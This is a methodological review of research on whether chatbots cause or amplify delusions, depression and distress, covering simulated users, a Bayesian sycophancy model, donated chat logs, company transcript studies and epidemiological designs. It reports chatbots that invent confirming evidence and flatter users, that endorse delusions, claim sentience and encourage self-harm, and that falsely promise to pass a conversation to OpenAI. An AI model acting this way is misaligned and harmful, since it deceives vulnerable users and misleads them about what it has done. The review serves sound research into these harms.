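Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, may respond worse than general assistants to teenagers in a crisis. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) simulated such teenagers and judged 83% of the general assistants' responses appropriate, compared with 22% of the companions'.

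### A mathematical model of a user

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, replaced the simulated user's script with equations. Their user wonders whether vaccines are dangerous. In the model they are safe, and each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that vaccines are dangerous, she says that they are dangerous 70% of the time and that they are safe 30% of the time.
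2. The chatbot looks at two news reports. Since vaccines are safe, each report has a 60% chance of being reassuring and a 40% chance of being alarming. If vaccines were dangerous, these chances would be reversed.
3. The chatbot passes on one report. With probability π it is sycophantic and gives the report that best supports what the user has just said, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
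4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. She assumes that the chatbot picked the report at random.

If p is her probability that vaccines are dangerous, an alarming report changes it to

0.6p / (0.6p + 0.4(1 − p)).

Suppose she starts undecided, at p = 0.5, and happens to say that vaccines are dangerous. A sycophantic chatbot gives her an alarming report, and p rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60. She is now more likely to repeat the claim in the next round. If she does and gets another alarming report, p rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69. Each alarming report multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each reassuring one divides them by 1.5. She therefore passes 99% certainty once she has heard 12 more alarming reports than reassuring ones.

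With an impartial chatbot, 40% of reports are alarming whatever the simulated user says, and her chance of becoming 99% certain of the falsehood is below 1%. If the chatbot is sycophantic with probability π = 0.8, the share of alarming reports is 0.8p + 0.08, where p is her confidence in the falsehood. That share is 48% when she is undecided and exceeds half once p passes 0.525, which takes only one alarming report. From then on, her belief tends to reinforce itself. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. The share of users who became 99% certain of the falsehood rose from almost none with an impartial chatbot to half with a fully sycophantic one.

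The user never makes a mistake in updating, but she wrongly treats the reports as a fair sample when they partly echo her own opinions. Telling her that the chatbot may be sycophantic reduces the danger, but she then has to work out how sycophantic it is from the same conversation. At values of π from 0.1 to 0.5, users who had been told this still spiralled more often than with an impartial chatbot. Forcing the chatbot to be truthful doesn't solve the problem either. At least one of its two reports is alarming in 64% of rounds (1 − 0.6²), so when she says that vaccines are dangerous, a chatbot that never lies can still show her an alarming report that often, instead of in 40% of rounds.

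The model proves that a chatbot can, in principle, create a disposition in a user who starts undecided, even if it only follows the user's lead. A test that counts only the ideas a chatbot introduces would miss this if its baseline classed undecided people as having no disposition. But the model gives no estimate of how often this happens. Chandra and colleagues chose the probabilities arbitrarily, and spirals become rarer if the user starts closer to the truth.

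An undecided start is also more plausible for vaccines than for a bizarre delusion. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the neighbours are spying through the walls already has a disposition towards the delusion. If they instead put the chance at one in a million, they would, in this model, mention the idea about once in a million rounds, so a chatbot that only follows the user's lead would almost never be able to reinforce it. To create a belief like this, a chatbot would normally have to introduce the idea itself.

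### Users who never log off

The main objection to these tests is that simulated users follow scripts. Unlike real people, they don't sleep, get bored, talk to family or recover. Kirgis and colleagues instructed theirs never to end the conversation and to restart it if it stalled. One simulated user reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at a hospital, but kept chatting. In *Lost in Delusion*, the script keeps the user's core belief fixed throughout the conversation, so even an excellent reply can't change it. Weilnhammer and colleagues told their simulated users to provoke failures, which is useful for finding weaknesses but makes the failure rates a poor guide to ordinary use.

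Contact with the outside world would matter even in the mathematical model. If the user heard one impartial outside report for every chatbot reply, at π = 0.8 her belief would have to pass 65%, rather than 52.5%, before it began to reinforce itself.

Simulations can also make chatbots look safer than they are. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with the people in 1,000 real conversations, mostly about practical tasks. The simulated users often failed to reproduce the communication problems that real users cause, so a chatbot may perform better in the test than in practice.

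The 27 clinicians who rated simulated exchanges for Weilnhammer and colleagues found 80% at least broadly plausible. But a plausible message doesn't show that a real person would have reached that state of mind after the same chatbot replies. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, point out that two people can write similar things in very different mental states. They propose asking real users, after short conversations, how certain they are, whether they would consider counterevidence and how strongly they want to continue, and then tracking their sleep and behaviour. They also suggest linking donated transcripts to health records, and testing conversations in which the user has no apparent vulnerability.

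It would be useful to test whether simulations predict how chatbots change real people's beliefs. Suppose simulated users become 20 points more certain of a suspicion with one chatbot and 5 points more certain with another. If real volunteers, randomly assigned to the same two chatbots, become 4 points and 1 point more certain, the simulation ranks the chatbots correctly but exaggerates their effects fivefold. If both groups of volunteers become 4 points more certain, the simulation predicted a difference that doesn't occur in real people, even if its messages look realistic.

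## Reading real conversation logs

A log of real conversations records what a person and a chatbot wrote to each other, and in what order. Scripted conversations can't supply this, because the script fixes the user's beliefs in advance. If a man believes he has a special mission, for example, a log that goes back far enough can show whether he wrote about it before the chatbot did, and whether he sounded more certain after the chatbot agreed.

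An analysis of such logs takes four steps:

1. Collect logs that begin well before the harm, ideally with everything the person wrote to any chatbot.
2. Label each message, for example by whether it endorses a delusion.
3. Find the earliest message that contains the harmful idea, and note who wrote it.
4. Model how each side's messages change what the other side writes later.

Early logs are often missing. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The eleven dated logs cover between 346 and 1,006 days. But five of the 19 contain only one conversation, which can't show how the person was thinking a month earlier.

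It can also be hard to decide who raised an idea. Suppose a man asks in message 40 whether time could run backwards. In message 41, the chatbot tells him that his question points to a law physicists have missed, and in message 58 he announces that he has discovered this law. The chatbot mentioned a discovery first, but it was responding to his question. Even if he had emailed a university about the same law years earlier, someone reading only the log would think the idea came from the chatbot.

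A log is also unreliable evidence of what happened outside the conversation. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, the Ontario plaintiff. When Brooks realised he had been misled and wanted to report it, ChatGPT falsely promised to pass the conversation on to OpenAI for review. Someone who took the log at face value would think OpenAI had received a report.

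### Four paths of influence

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed model of who influences whom. It is based on 390,447 messages from chat logs donated by 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They were recruited through the Human Line Project, the support group mentioned earlier, or through media contacts. Ten had mostly used GPT-4o, which did much worse than its successor in the simulated tests, so the results may not hold for newer chatbots.

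A language model read each message, along with the three before it, and recorded whether the message endorsed a delusion, defined as apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible. Fiction, jokes and hypotheticals didn't count. By this measure, 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion. Part of the gap may be because chatbots tend to write longer messages, which have more room for an endorsement.

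A delusional message can affect later messages along four paths:

- from the chatbot to the user
- from the user to the chatbot
- from the user to the user's own later messages
- from the chatbot to its own later messages

In the model, each delusional message is an impulse that makes later delusional messages more likely and fades with every turn. If another impulse arrives before the last one has faded, the two add up. For a user's message, the equation is

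log-odds of a delusion = baseline + influence of the chatbot's earlier messages + influence of the user's own earlier messages.

An equation of the same form describes the chatbot's messages. The odds are the chance that a message is delusional divided by the chance that it isn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds.

### A model in which the chatbot only echoes

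To test whether the users drove these conversations and the chatbots merely repeated their ideas, Mehta and colleagues fitted a second model that left out the path from chatbot to user. The full model gave the observed labels a higher probability than the reduced one did. Its log-likelihood (the logarithm of that probability) was −128,698.67, compared with −130,192.91 for the reduced model.

The test statistic is twice the difference, or about 2,988. The test has 3 degrees of freedom because the full model has three extra parameters: the average strength of the chatbot's influence, how much that strength varies between people, and how fast the influence fades. If chatbot messages didn't help predict user messages, the statistic would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation for a value this large.

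But the size of the statistic depends on the amount of data as well as the strength of the link. Across the users' 180,921 messages, the full model gave the correct label a probability about 0.8% higher, on average, than the reduced model did. The chatbot's messages clearly help predict what the user will write next, but they add only a little to what can be predicted from the user's own messages.

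### How fast the influence fades

For influence from user to chatbot, the estimated strength is 5.68 and the decay rate is 1.51 per turn. From chatbot to user, they are 1.25 and 0.86. After *t* turns, the influence of a single delusional message is therefore

user to chatbot: 5.68 × e^(−1.51*t*)
chatbot to user: 1.25 × e^(−0.86*t*)

The user's influence starts higher but fades faster, so the two curves cross at *t* = ln(5.68 / 1.25) / (1.51 − 0.86), or about 2.3 turns.

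The starting value of 5.68 overstates the user's influence because the model applies one turn of decay before the first reply. The table shows the effect of one delusional message on the other side's next three messages, for a typical participant and with all other influences set to zero.

| | Added to the chatbot's log-odds | Chance that the chatbot endorses a delusion | Added to the user's log-odds | Chance that the user endorses a delusion |
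|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 7.1% | – | 4.8% |
| First reply | 1.25 | 21% | 0.53 | 7.9% |
| Second reply | 0.28 | 9.2% | 0.22 | 6.0% |
| Third reply | 0.06 | 7.5% | 0.09 | 5.3% |

Mehta and colleagues conclude that users have a strong but brief influence on chatbots, while chatbots have a longer-lasting influence on users. The chatbot's influence does last longer, but by the time it is the larger of the two, both have nearly disappeared. One delusional message from a user has a larger total effect on the chatbot over all later turns (1.6) than one from the chatbot has on the user (0.9). The chatbots' average influence over the whole dataset was nevertheless higher (0.38 compared with 0.24), largely because they sent more than twice as many delusional messages.

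Each side's influence on itself lasts much longer, with a half-life of about two and a half turns. After five delusional replies in a row, this path alone raises the chance that the chatbot's next reply is delusional from 7% to about 60%. The corresponding figure for users is about 34%. On average, the chatbot's influence on itself was the strongest of the four paths, at 1.09. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user starts it, and they recommend testing whether chatbots can recover after a bad reply.

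The chatbot's effect on itself is probably real, since a long delusional history also made some models' replies worse in the simulated tests. But the estimate may be too high. If a user asks for a 20-chapter book about a pseudoscientific theory, one chapter at a time, the chatbot will write 20 delusional messages in a row, even if the earlier chapters don't affect the later ones.

### Prediction from the past

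Comparing the two models tests for what economists call Granger causality, after Clive Granger, who proposed it in 1969. One series of events Granger-causes another if including its past improves a forecast based only on the other's past. For example, a falling barometer Granger-causes rain because it improves on a forecast based only on earlier rain, even though changing the barometer's reading would not affect the weather.

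A chatbot's messages could similarly predict a delusion without contributing to it. Suppose a man who believes he is a prophet asks for a sermon. His request doesn't endorse a delusion, so it isn't labeled. The chatbot writes that he is a prophet, and he replies that this is true. In the data, the chatbot's endorsement comes before his, although he would have said the same thing without it.

Mistakes in the labels can have the same effect. About a third of the user messages that the software flagged as delusional were false alarms (a precision of 0.67), judged against the majority view of three human raters. It also missed about a fifth of the messages that the raters considered delusional. If the software misses a user's delusional message but flags the chatbot's agreement, the chatbot will appear to have expressed the delusion first. The statistical model treats all labels as correct. The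 raters agreed with each other only moderately. A label also describes what someone wrote, which may differ from what they believed.

The model also resets all influence to zero at the start of each conversation. A woman who becomes convinced on Monday night that the chatbot is conscious will still be convinced on Tuesday, but the model cannot carry her belief over. If the chatbot mentions its consciousness on Tuesday before she does, she will seem to be following its lead.

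Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that temporal order is necessary but not sufficient for causation. All 19 people in their sample had experienced delusions and chose to give their logs to a study of chatbot harms. Without a comparison group of people who received similar replies and did not become delusional, the logs can't show how dangerous such replies are for users in general. People who became delusional may also have been unusually easy to influence, in which case the estimates are too high for other users.

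The study therefore supports mutual reinforcement once a delusion has begun, but doesn't prove it. It doesn't show how the delusions began, because in its model the first delusional message in each conversation comes from the baseline, which is left unexplained. The baseline is higher for chatbots (7.1%) than for users (4.8%), but this doesn't show that chatbots started the delusions, because ChatGPT can draw on its memory of earlier conversations and a user can prompt a delusional reply without endorsing a delusion.

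### How the delusions began

Moore and colleagues worked with an overlapping set of transcripts and briefly summarized each person's case. In some cases, the user seems to have supplied the idea. One person brainstormed inventions, such as hair that acts as an antenna for consciousness, with the chatbot's encouragement. This user also reported earlier mental health diagnoses, which makes amplification more likely.

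In at least three cases, the chatbot supplied a central part of the delusion:

- One user came to believe that they had invented a way to see into the future, based on the chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics, and decided to notify space agencies.
- Another asked for mind-blowing insights about reality. The chatbot created a new framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the two then developed together.
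- A third was discussing whether AI is sentient and brought up articles and other people's accounts that suggested otherwise. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something that others wanted to suppress.

The third case comes closest to creating a new disposition, because the user was still looking at counterevidence when the chatbot argued against it. But the summary doesn't show what the user believed before the discussion.

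Several other cases began with fiction. One user was writing a screenplay, became attached to a recurring character and had the chatbot play that character. After the chatbot wrote love letters, the user developed romantic feelings for it. When people write fiction with a chatbot, it may be impossible to say who raised an idea, because both contribute to the story and neither has to present it as true. The delusion begins when the user stops treating the story as fiction, and there may be no single message where this happens.

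Moore and colleagues also judge from reading the logs that users often believed the chatbot was sentient before they developed other delusions. Chatbots encouraged this belief by claiming to have feelings or consciousness in 18 of the 19 logs. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience within the next three messages. This is consistent with the user influencing the chatbot, but a user who was talking about love may also have asked whether the chatbot could feel it.

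These histories are more varied than the account in Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), which describes a person presenting an unusual idea and the chatbot affirming it or helping to build on it. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who said they had been through such a spiral, many of whom had also donated logs. They had often started with practical tasks before moving on to emotional support, role-play or work on expansive theories. An ordinary beginning is compatible with the chatbot having created a new disposition, but someone who already had a strong disposition may also start by asking for career advice.

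Moore and colleagues labelled messages systematically but did not report who first raised each delusion, so the summaries don't show how many began with the user and how many with the chatbot. They had no official diagnoses, and they warn that the logs often don't cover a person's whole history with chatbots.

The published figures on suicide cover only what happened after the user raised the subject. Moore and colleagues found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. These replies could have made an existing danger worse, but the figures can't show how the suicidal thoughts began.

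### Whether users asked for validation

AI companies can study far more conversations than researchers who depend on donated chat logs, including conversations with people who came to no harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude models rated how likely each conversation was to distort the user's view of reality. They rated this potential as severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The severe category includes confirming a delusion and giving the user fabricated information.

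The researchers then used software to group 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential by what the user and Claude did. Most often, users sought validation, Claude gave it, and the users built on it. In most groups, the distortion escalated during the conversation. Claude rarely invented false information. Anthropic's summary says that users "are not being passively manipulated" and that they actively seek such replies.

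This is the best large-scale evidence that chatbots mostly follow ideas that users bring to them. It fits amplification better than creation, though users who ask for agreement can still be harmed by getting it. But it doesn't show that users had these ideas before they began using Claude, because Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation. Someone who asks Claude on Friday to confirm a plot may have got the idea from Claude on Monday. Whether a user is "seeking validation" is also a matter of interpretation. One of their examples, "am I crazy?", could equally be a request for an honest answer.

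The ratings are fairly rough. More than 95% of them were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a severe case rated as moderate would count as agreement. In 0.048% of conversations, the raters also found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. Most of these users kept the belief, and Anthropic reports that such users still tended to rate their conversations favourably. A company that relied on user ratings to find this harm would miss much of it.

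Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked for personal advice. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of those where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. One explanation is that Claude gives in to pressure, which would fit the strong influence from user to chatbot in the donated logs. But relationship conversations had both more pushback and more sycophancy than average, so the topic may account for part of the difference. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the person would have asked instead.

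### Replaying a log with a different chatbot

Researchers can have a new model take the chatbot's side of a real log, much as Nicholls and colleagues did with the role-played user Lee, and compare its replies with the original ones. *DelusionEval* does this using 677 conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and finds that current chatbots still show many of the same behaviours. Anthropic ran a similar test on conversations in which older versions of Claude had been sycophantic. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, were less sycophantic when they continued those conversations.

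Researchers can't replay the user's side of a log with a new model, because every later message responds to what the original chatbot wrote. If the new model disputes a man's theory at message 300, his real message 301 doesn't respond to that objection. He might have dropped the theory, argued back or switched to a chatbot that agreed with him.

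## Comparing populations of users over time

A cohort study provides the comparison group that the donated chat logs lack. Researchers measure the dispositions of many people, record who starts using a chatbot, and later compare users with non-users who had the same disposition at the start.

In an invented example, 10,000 adults answer a questionnaire about paranoid ideas before any of them uses a chatbot, and 2,000 score high enough to count as disposed to paranoia. A year later, researchers count the heavy users and the episodes of severe paranoia.

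| | Disposed | Not disposed | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 1,200 | 1,600 | 2,800 |
| Episodes among heavy users | 180 (15%) | 24 (1.5%) | 204 (7.3%) |
| Other people | 800 | 6,400 | 7,200 |
| Episodes among other people | 80 (10%) | 64 (1%) | 144 (2%) |
| Risk ratio | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

Overall, heavy users have 3.6 times the risk of other people, or 148 more episodes than they would have had at the others' rate. More than half of this excess is selection, because disposed people were three times as likely to become heavy users. Among people with the same disposition, the risk ratio is only 1.5, so heavy use accounts for 68 of the 148 extra episodes, 60 through amplification and 8 through creation. These figures hold only if heavy users and other people with the same disposition were alike in everything else that affects paranoia, such as sleep.

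Existing research falls far short of this design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on mental health effects as limited, with small samples and few long-term studies. In November 2026, the commentary *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* still called for independent research that follows users over time.

### Surveys at one point in time

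Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people in April and May 2025. About 10% used AI at least once a day. On a standard questionnaire, 32.0% of these daily users had at least moderate depression, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, gender, income, education and similar factors, the odds of at least moderate depression were 1.29 times as high for daily users as for everyone else (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46).

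The link between AI use and depressive symptoms was strongest at ages 45 to 64, with an odds ratio of 1.54, and was not significant among people under 25 or over 64. Personal use was associated with more symptoms, but use for work or school was not. People who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than non-users on the 27-point scale, and people who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. If AI use caused depression, one might expect the heaviest users to have the most symptoms, although the effect could also level off.

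The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, measures how strong a confounder would have to be to produce such a link by itself. It starts from a risk ratio (RR). For a common outcome, the square root of the odds ratio is a rough substitute, and the square root of 1.3 is about 1.14. The E-value is then

RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.14 + √(1.14 × 0.14) ≈ 1.54.

A confounder that is 1.54 times as common among daily users and multiplies the risk of depression by 1.54 could explain the whole link. If one of these ratios is smaller, the other has to be larger. The square root only approximates the risk ratio. Converting with the 25.9% rate among other people instead gives a risk ratio of about 1.2 and an E-value of about 1.7, which is still low.

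Earlier depression could easily be that strong, and Perlis and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out an effect of existing psychiatric diagnoses. Suppose 30% of daily users and 20% of other people have been depressed before, and that this triples their risk of being depressed now, from 18.5% to 55.5%. Then 29.6% of daily users and 25.9% of other people would be depressed, a risk ratio of 1.14, even if AI had no effect on anyone.

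The E-value covers confounding but not reverse causation, in which the outcome leads to the exposure. Perlis and colleagues consider their results equally consistent with depression leading people to use AI more.

How often people use AI may also be too crude a measure. Among Chinese university students, *Beyond Frequency* found no link between overall use and depressive symptoms after adjustment. Students who used AI to search for information had slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for chat or companionship had slightly more. But the link with more symptoms was a little stronger for writing help than for companionship. Writing help is unlikely to cause depression, and students who are struggling with their coursework may just need more of that help.

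For psychosis, the closest equivalent is a July 2025 survey of Americans aged 18 to 25. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) analysed 952 responses to a screening questionnaire for early signs of psychosis. People at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have tried generative AI, but among people who had tried it, those at elevated risk used it more intensively.

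| Among people who had used AI | Low risk | Elevated risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it several times a day | 9.9% | 22.0% | 2.56 |
| Start six or more conversations a day | 9.5% | 18.0% | 2.10 |
| Used it on the day of the survey | 30.5% | 42.7% | 1.70 |
| Spend more than 30 minutes per session | 10.4% | 13.3% | 1.32 (not significant) |

If just trying a chatbot were often enough to create a disposition to psychosis, people who had tried one should have more symptoms than people who hadn't. Buck and Maheux found no significant difference, but only 106 people in their survey had never used AI, so they could have missed a modest difference.

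The link with intensive use fits selection, amplification and creation about equally well. Heavy use may also be an early symptom. A man in the first stage of psychosis may see hidden connections and ask a chatbot about them, so his use would rise before his diagnosis even if the replies had no effect on him. Because Buck and Maheux measured symptoms and use at the same time, their risk score can't serve as a baseline.

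### Which came first

To find out whether use or symptoms came first, researchers can measure both at least twice and relate earlier use to later symptoms. This is called lagging the exposure. A common version, the cross-lagged panel model, tests both directions at once:

later depression = *a* × earlier depression + *b* × earlier AI use
later AI use = *c* × earlier AI use + *d* × earlier depression

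If *b* is above zero, people who used more AI became more depressed than their earlier depression would predict. If *d* is above zero, depressed people increased their use, as we would expect from selection.

Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, fitted this model to 3,843 Chinese adolescents who answered questionnaires in the spring and autumn semesters of 2022. They measured dependence on AI rather than use, with items such as feeling anxious and upset without it. Teenagers who were one standard deviation more depressed in spring were about 0.10 standard deviations more dependent in autumn, and the estimate for anxiety was 0.08. The estimates for dependence in spring predicting depression and anxiety in autumn were both 0.02 and not significant. Wanting to escape from problems and wanting company explained part of the link from distress to dependence.

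This is evidence for selection, but it reveals little about today's chatbots, because the questionnaire's definition of AI included service robots and voice assistants such as Siri, and ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review by Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), concludes that symptoms precede AI use more consistently than they follow it. But it cites this same Chinese study for that conclusion, so it adds little independent support.

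*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed adults in four Western countries for a year. Of the 2,149 people who answered at least one of its four surveys, spaced four months apart, 979 answered all of them (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). When loneliness was measured with a single question about emotional isolation, lonelier people later used chatbots more for social purposes, and people who increased such use later felt lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, only the link from feeling disconnected to later chatbot use was significant.

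The result for emotional isolation is consistent with selection followed by amplification. However, a single question is a noisy measure, and Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory. They found no sign that events such as a breakup or a move led people to use chatbots more. That makes these confounders less likely, but there are many others.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were heavily engaged at the second survey had lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person. Once the researchers accounted for current engagement, engagement a year earlier had no clear link with well-being. The researchers infer that sustained use lowers well-being by displacing human company. But they measured current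 engagement, time with other people and well-being in the same survey, so their data fit the reverse explanation equally well, that unhappy people with few friends are more likely to keep using the app.

A lag of a few months may also be too short for psychosis. In the South London records described earlier, symptoms went back roughly two years before doctors recognised the first episode. To exclude all chatbot use that might be an early symptom, researchers would have to ignore the last two years of use before each diagnosis. They would then miss any harm that develops faster, as in the case of the Danish student who became severely manic within eight weeks. Measuring both use and symptoms every month would be better, because it could show which rises first.

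### New users, siblings and people as their own controls

A study that recruits people who already use a chatbot misses those who have quit. Suppose 1,000 people try a companion app, 50 of them become distressed in the first month, and 40 of those 50 delete it. A study that recruits users in the second month will find 10 distressed people among the remaining 960, or about 1%, even though 5% became distressed in the first month. Quitting is common. In the Character.AI follow-up, 108 of the 439 people had stopped using it. A *new-user design* avoids this problem by enrolling people before their first use and counting everyone, including those who quit.

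People who have not yet used generative AI are hard to find. In Buck and Maheux's survey, 89% of the young adults had already used it. Researchers could instead enrol people about to start using a companion app and compare them with people starting to use a general assistant.

A *case-crossover study* uses each patient as their own control, comparing their chatbot use in the week before a crisis with their use in an ordinary week some months earlier. Suppose that out of 200 patients, 60 used a chatbot heavily only in the week before the crisis, 30 did so only in the ordinary week, and 110 used it about equally in both. The odds ratio is 60 / 30 = 2. Lasting factors such as a patient's genes and childhood can't explain this result, because they were the same in both weeks. Lost sleep could explain it, and so could an illness that was already driving the patient to the chatbot, which would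 make heavy use an early symptom.

A *sibling comparison* accounts for much of what siblings share, including parents, a childhood home and some of their genes. If heavy chatbot users are twice as likely as other people to develop psychosis, but only 1.2 times as likely as their own siblings who rarely use chatbots, family background probably explains most of the link. But the comparison doesn't account for differences between siblings, such as one having been bullied or started taking drugs, which could lead to both psychosis and heavy chatbot use.

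Researchers can look for remaining bias with a *negative control*, a comparison in which the chatbot can't have had an effect. For example, if future users had more antipsychotic prescriptions than non-users in the year before their first chat, the two groups differed from the start. Researchers can also study a different exposure, such as playing online chess late at night. If heavy chess players have as much excess psychosis as heavy chatbot users, staying up late is a better explanation than the chatbot's replies.

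Perlis and colleagues made a similar check for social media. How often people used it was unrelated to how often they used AI, and adjusting for it didn't change the link between AI use and depression, so social media use is an unlikely explanation. People with jobs tend to be in better health, which may be why using AI for work showed no link with depression, so that result doesn't establish that AI is harmless in itself.

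Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, combined several of these designs. They found 3,451 Reddit users who called their companion on the app Replika "my Replika" or "my Rep", and collected all of each user's Reddit posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They matched these people with similar Reddit users who wrote about general chatbots, voice assistants or no AI at all, then compared how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences. If depressed language rose from 4% to 6% of posts among Replika users and from 4% to 5% in a comparison group, the estimated effect would be 1 percentage point.

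After their first post, Replika users expressed more grief and wrote more about loneliness, depression, suicidal thoughts and relationships, relative to the comparison groups. This is stronger evidence than a single survey, because lasting differences between the groups cancel out. But a bereavement shortly before the first post could have led someone both to Replika and to writing about grief. The first post may also come months after the first use. Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, which upset many users, so some of the distress may be a reaction to the removal. An average over all users also can't show whether Replika amplified existing dispositions or created new ones.

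### Releases, withdrawals and outages

When a company changes or withdraws a chatbot, many people's exposure to it changes on the same day, and they didn't choose the date. This avoids the problem that people may use a chatbot more because they are getting worse.

Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, compiled 30 such changes, including the closure of the companion app Soulmate and OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o in August 2025. They analysed 19 of them using 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. Software classified each one for signs of, for example, anxiety or suicidal thoughts. Their statistical model, an interrupted time series, has five parts:

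daily level = usual level + existing trend + outside events + jump on the day of the change + new trend afterwards

Forums about films, mental health and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa provided a basis for estimating the influence of outside events. Anxiety, stress, suicidal expression and the emotional intensity of grief all jumped. Several kinds of distress, including suicidal expression and loneliness, rose more when a change removed or severely restricted a way of relating to the companion.

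Part of this result may come from how Do and colleagues chose the changes. They included a change only if it cut off users' access completely or had provoked a documented negative reaction. Different people may also post on the forum after a change, such as angry users who normally only read it. Distress at losing a chatbot doesn't show whether the chatbot had been good for its users. They may miss something that helped them or something they had become dependent on, and two weeks is too short to tell whether they are better off without it.

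The effect of a release is harder to isolate when other changes happen around the same time. Morrin and colleagues analysed 185 reports, of which 86 gave a date for the start of the harm, and most of these dates fell between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI had released an update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and ChatGPT had also begun to remember earlier chats. Morrin and colleagues note that growing use could explain the pattern. The date when the support group began collecting the reports, 7 August 2025, could also explain it, because people are more likely to report recent events. OpenAI reversed the update within days, so the update alone is a poor explanation for harm that began in September. Bergson and colleagues found 28 cases at Vanderbilt, 24 of which date from after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, but ChatGPT had far more users by then.

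A rule that applies to only some users provides a better comparison. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats by late November. Researchers could compare hospital visits for self-harm among 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds before and after the ban. Suppose visits fell from 1,000 to 950 a month among 17-year-olds and from 1,000 to 990 among 18-year-olds. The ban would have prevented about 40 visits a month, assuming the two ages would otherwise have followed the same trend. This would be a net figure, because the ban may also have caused some visits by distressing teenagers. It would also understate the effect of the chats if many teenagers lied about their age or moved to another app.

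Outages are even less predictable for users. They could show whether people sleep more when a chatbot is unavailable at night, but most last only hours, which is too short to show whether a delusion fades without it.

### A rise followed by a dip

Counts over time can also help distinguish acceleration, where the exposure brings forward cases that would have occurred anyway, from excess cases, which would not have occurred without it. For example, deaths rise during heat waves and sometimes fall below normal afterwards, because some of the people who died would otherwise have died within weeks.

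Suppose that a region normally has 100 first episodes of psychosis a month and that a very sycophantic chatbot is available there only in March.

| First episodes | March | April | May | June | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Acceleration only | 130 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 400 |
| Excess cases only | 130 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 430 |
| Half of each | 130 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 415 |

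With acceleration, 30 people who would have fallen ill between April and June fall ill in March instead, so the later counts dip. Creation should cause no dip, because it adds cases among people who would have stayed well. Amplification can also produce these excess cases, when a mild tendency grows into an episode that would otherwise never have occurred. Checking for a dip therefore separates acceleration from excess cases, but to separate creation from amplification, researchers would also need to know how many of the people with excess cases lacked the disposition beforehand.

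The dip appears only when the exposure ends or weakens. If the chatbot stayed available and brought every case forward by three months, the monthly count would rise at first and then return to 100, because the cases moved out of each month would be replaced by as many from later months. If the chatbot kept creating new cases, the monthly count would stay above 100.

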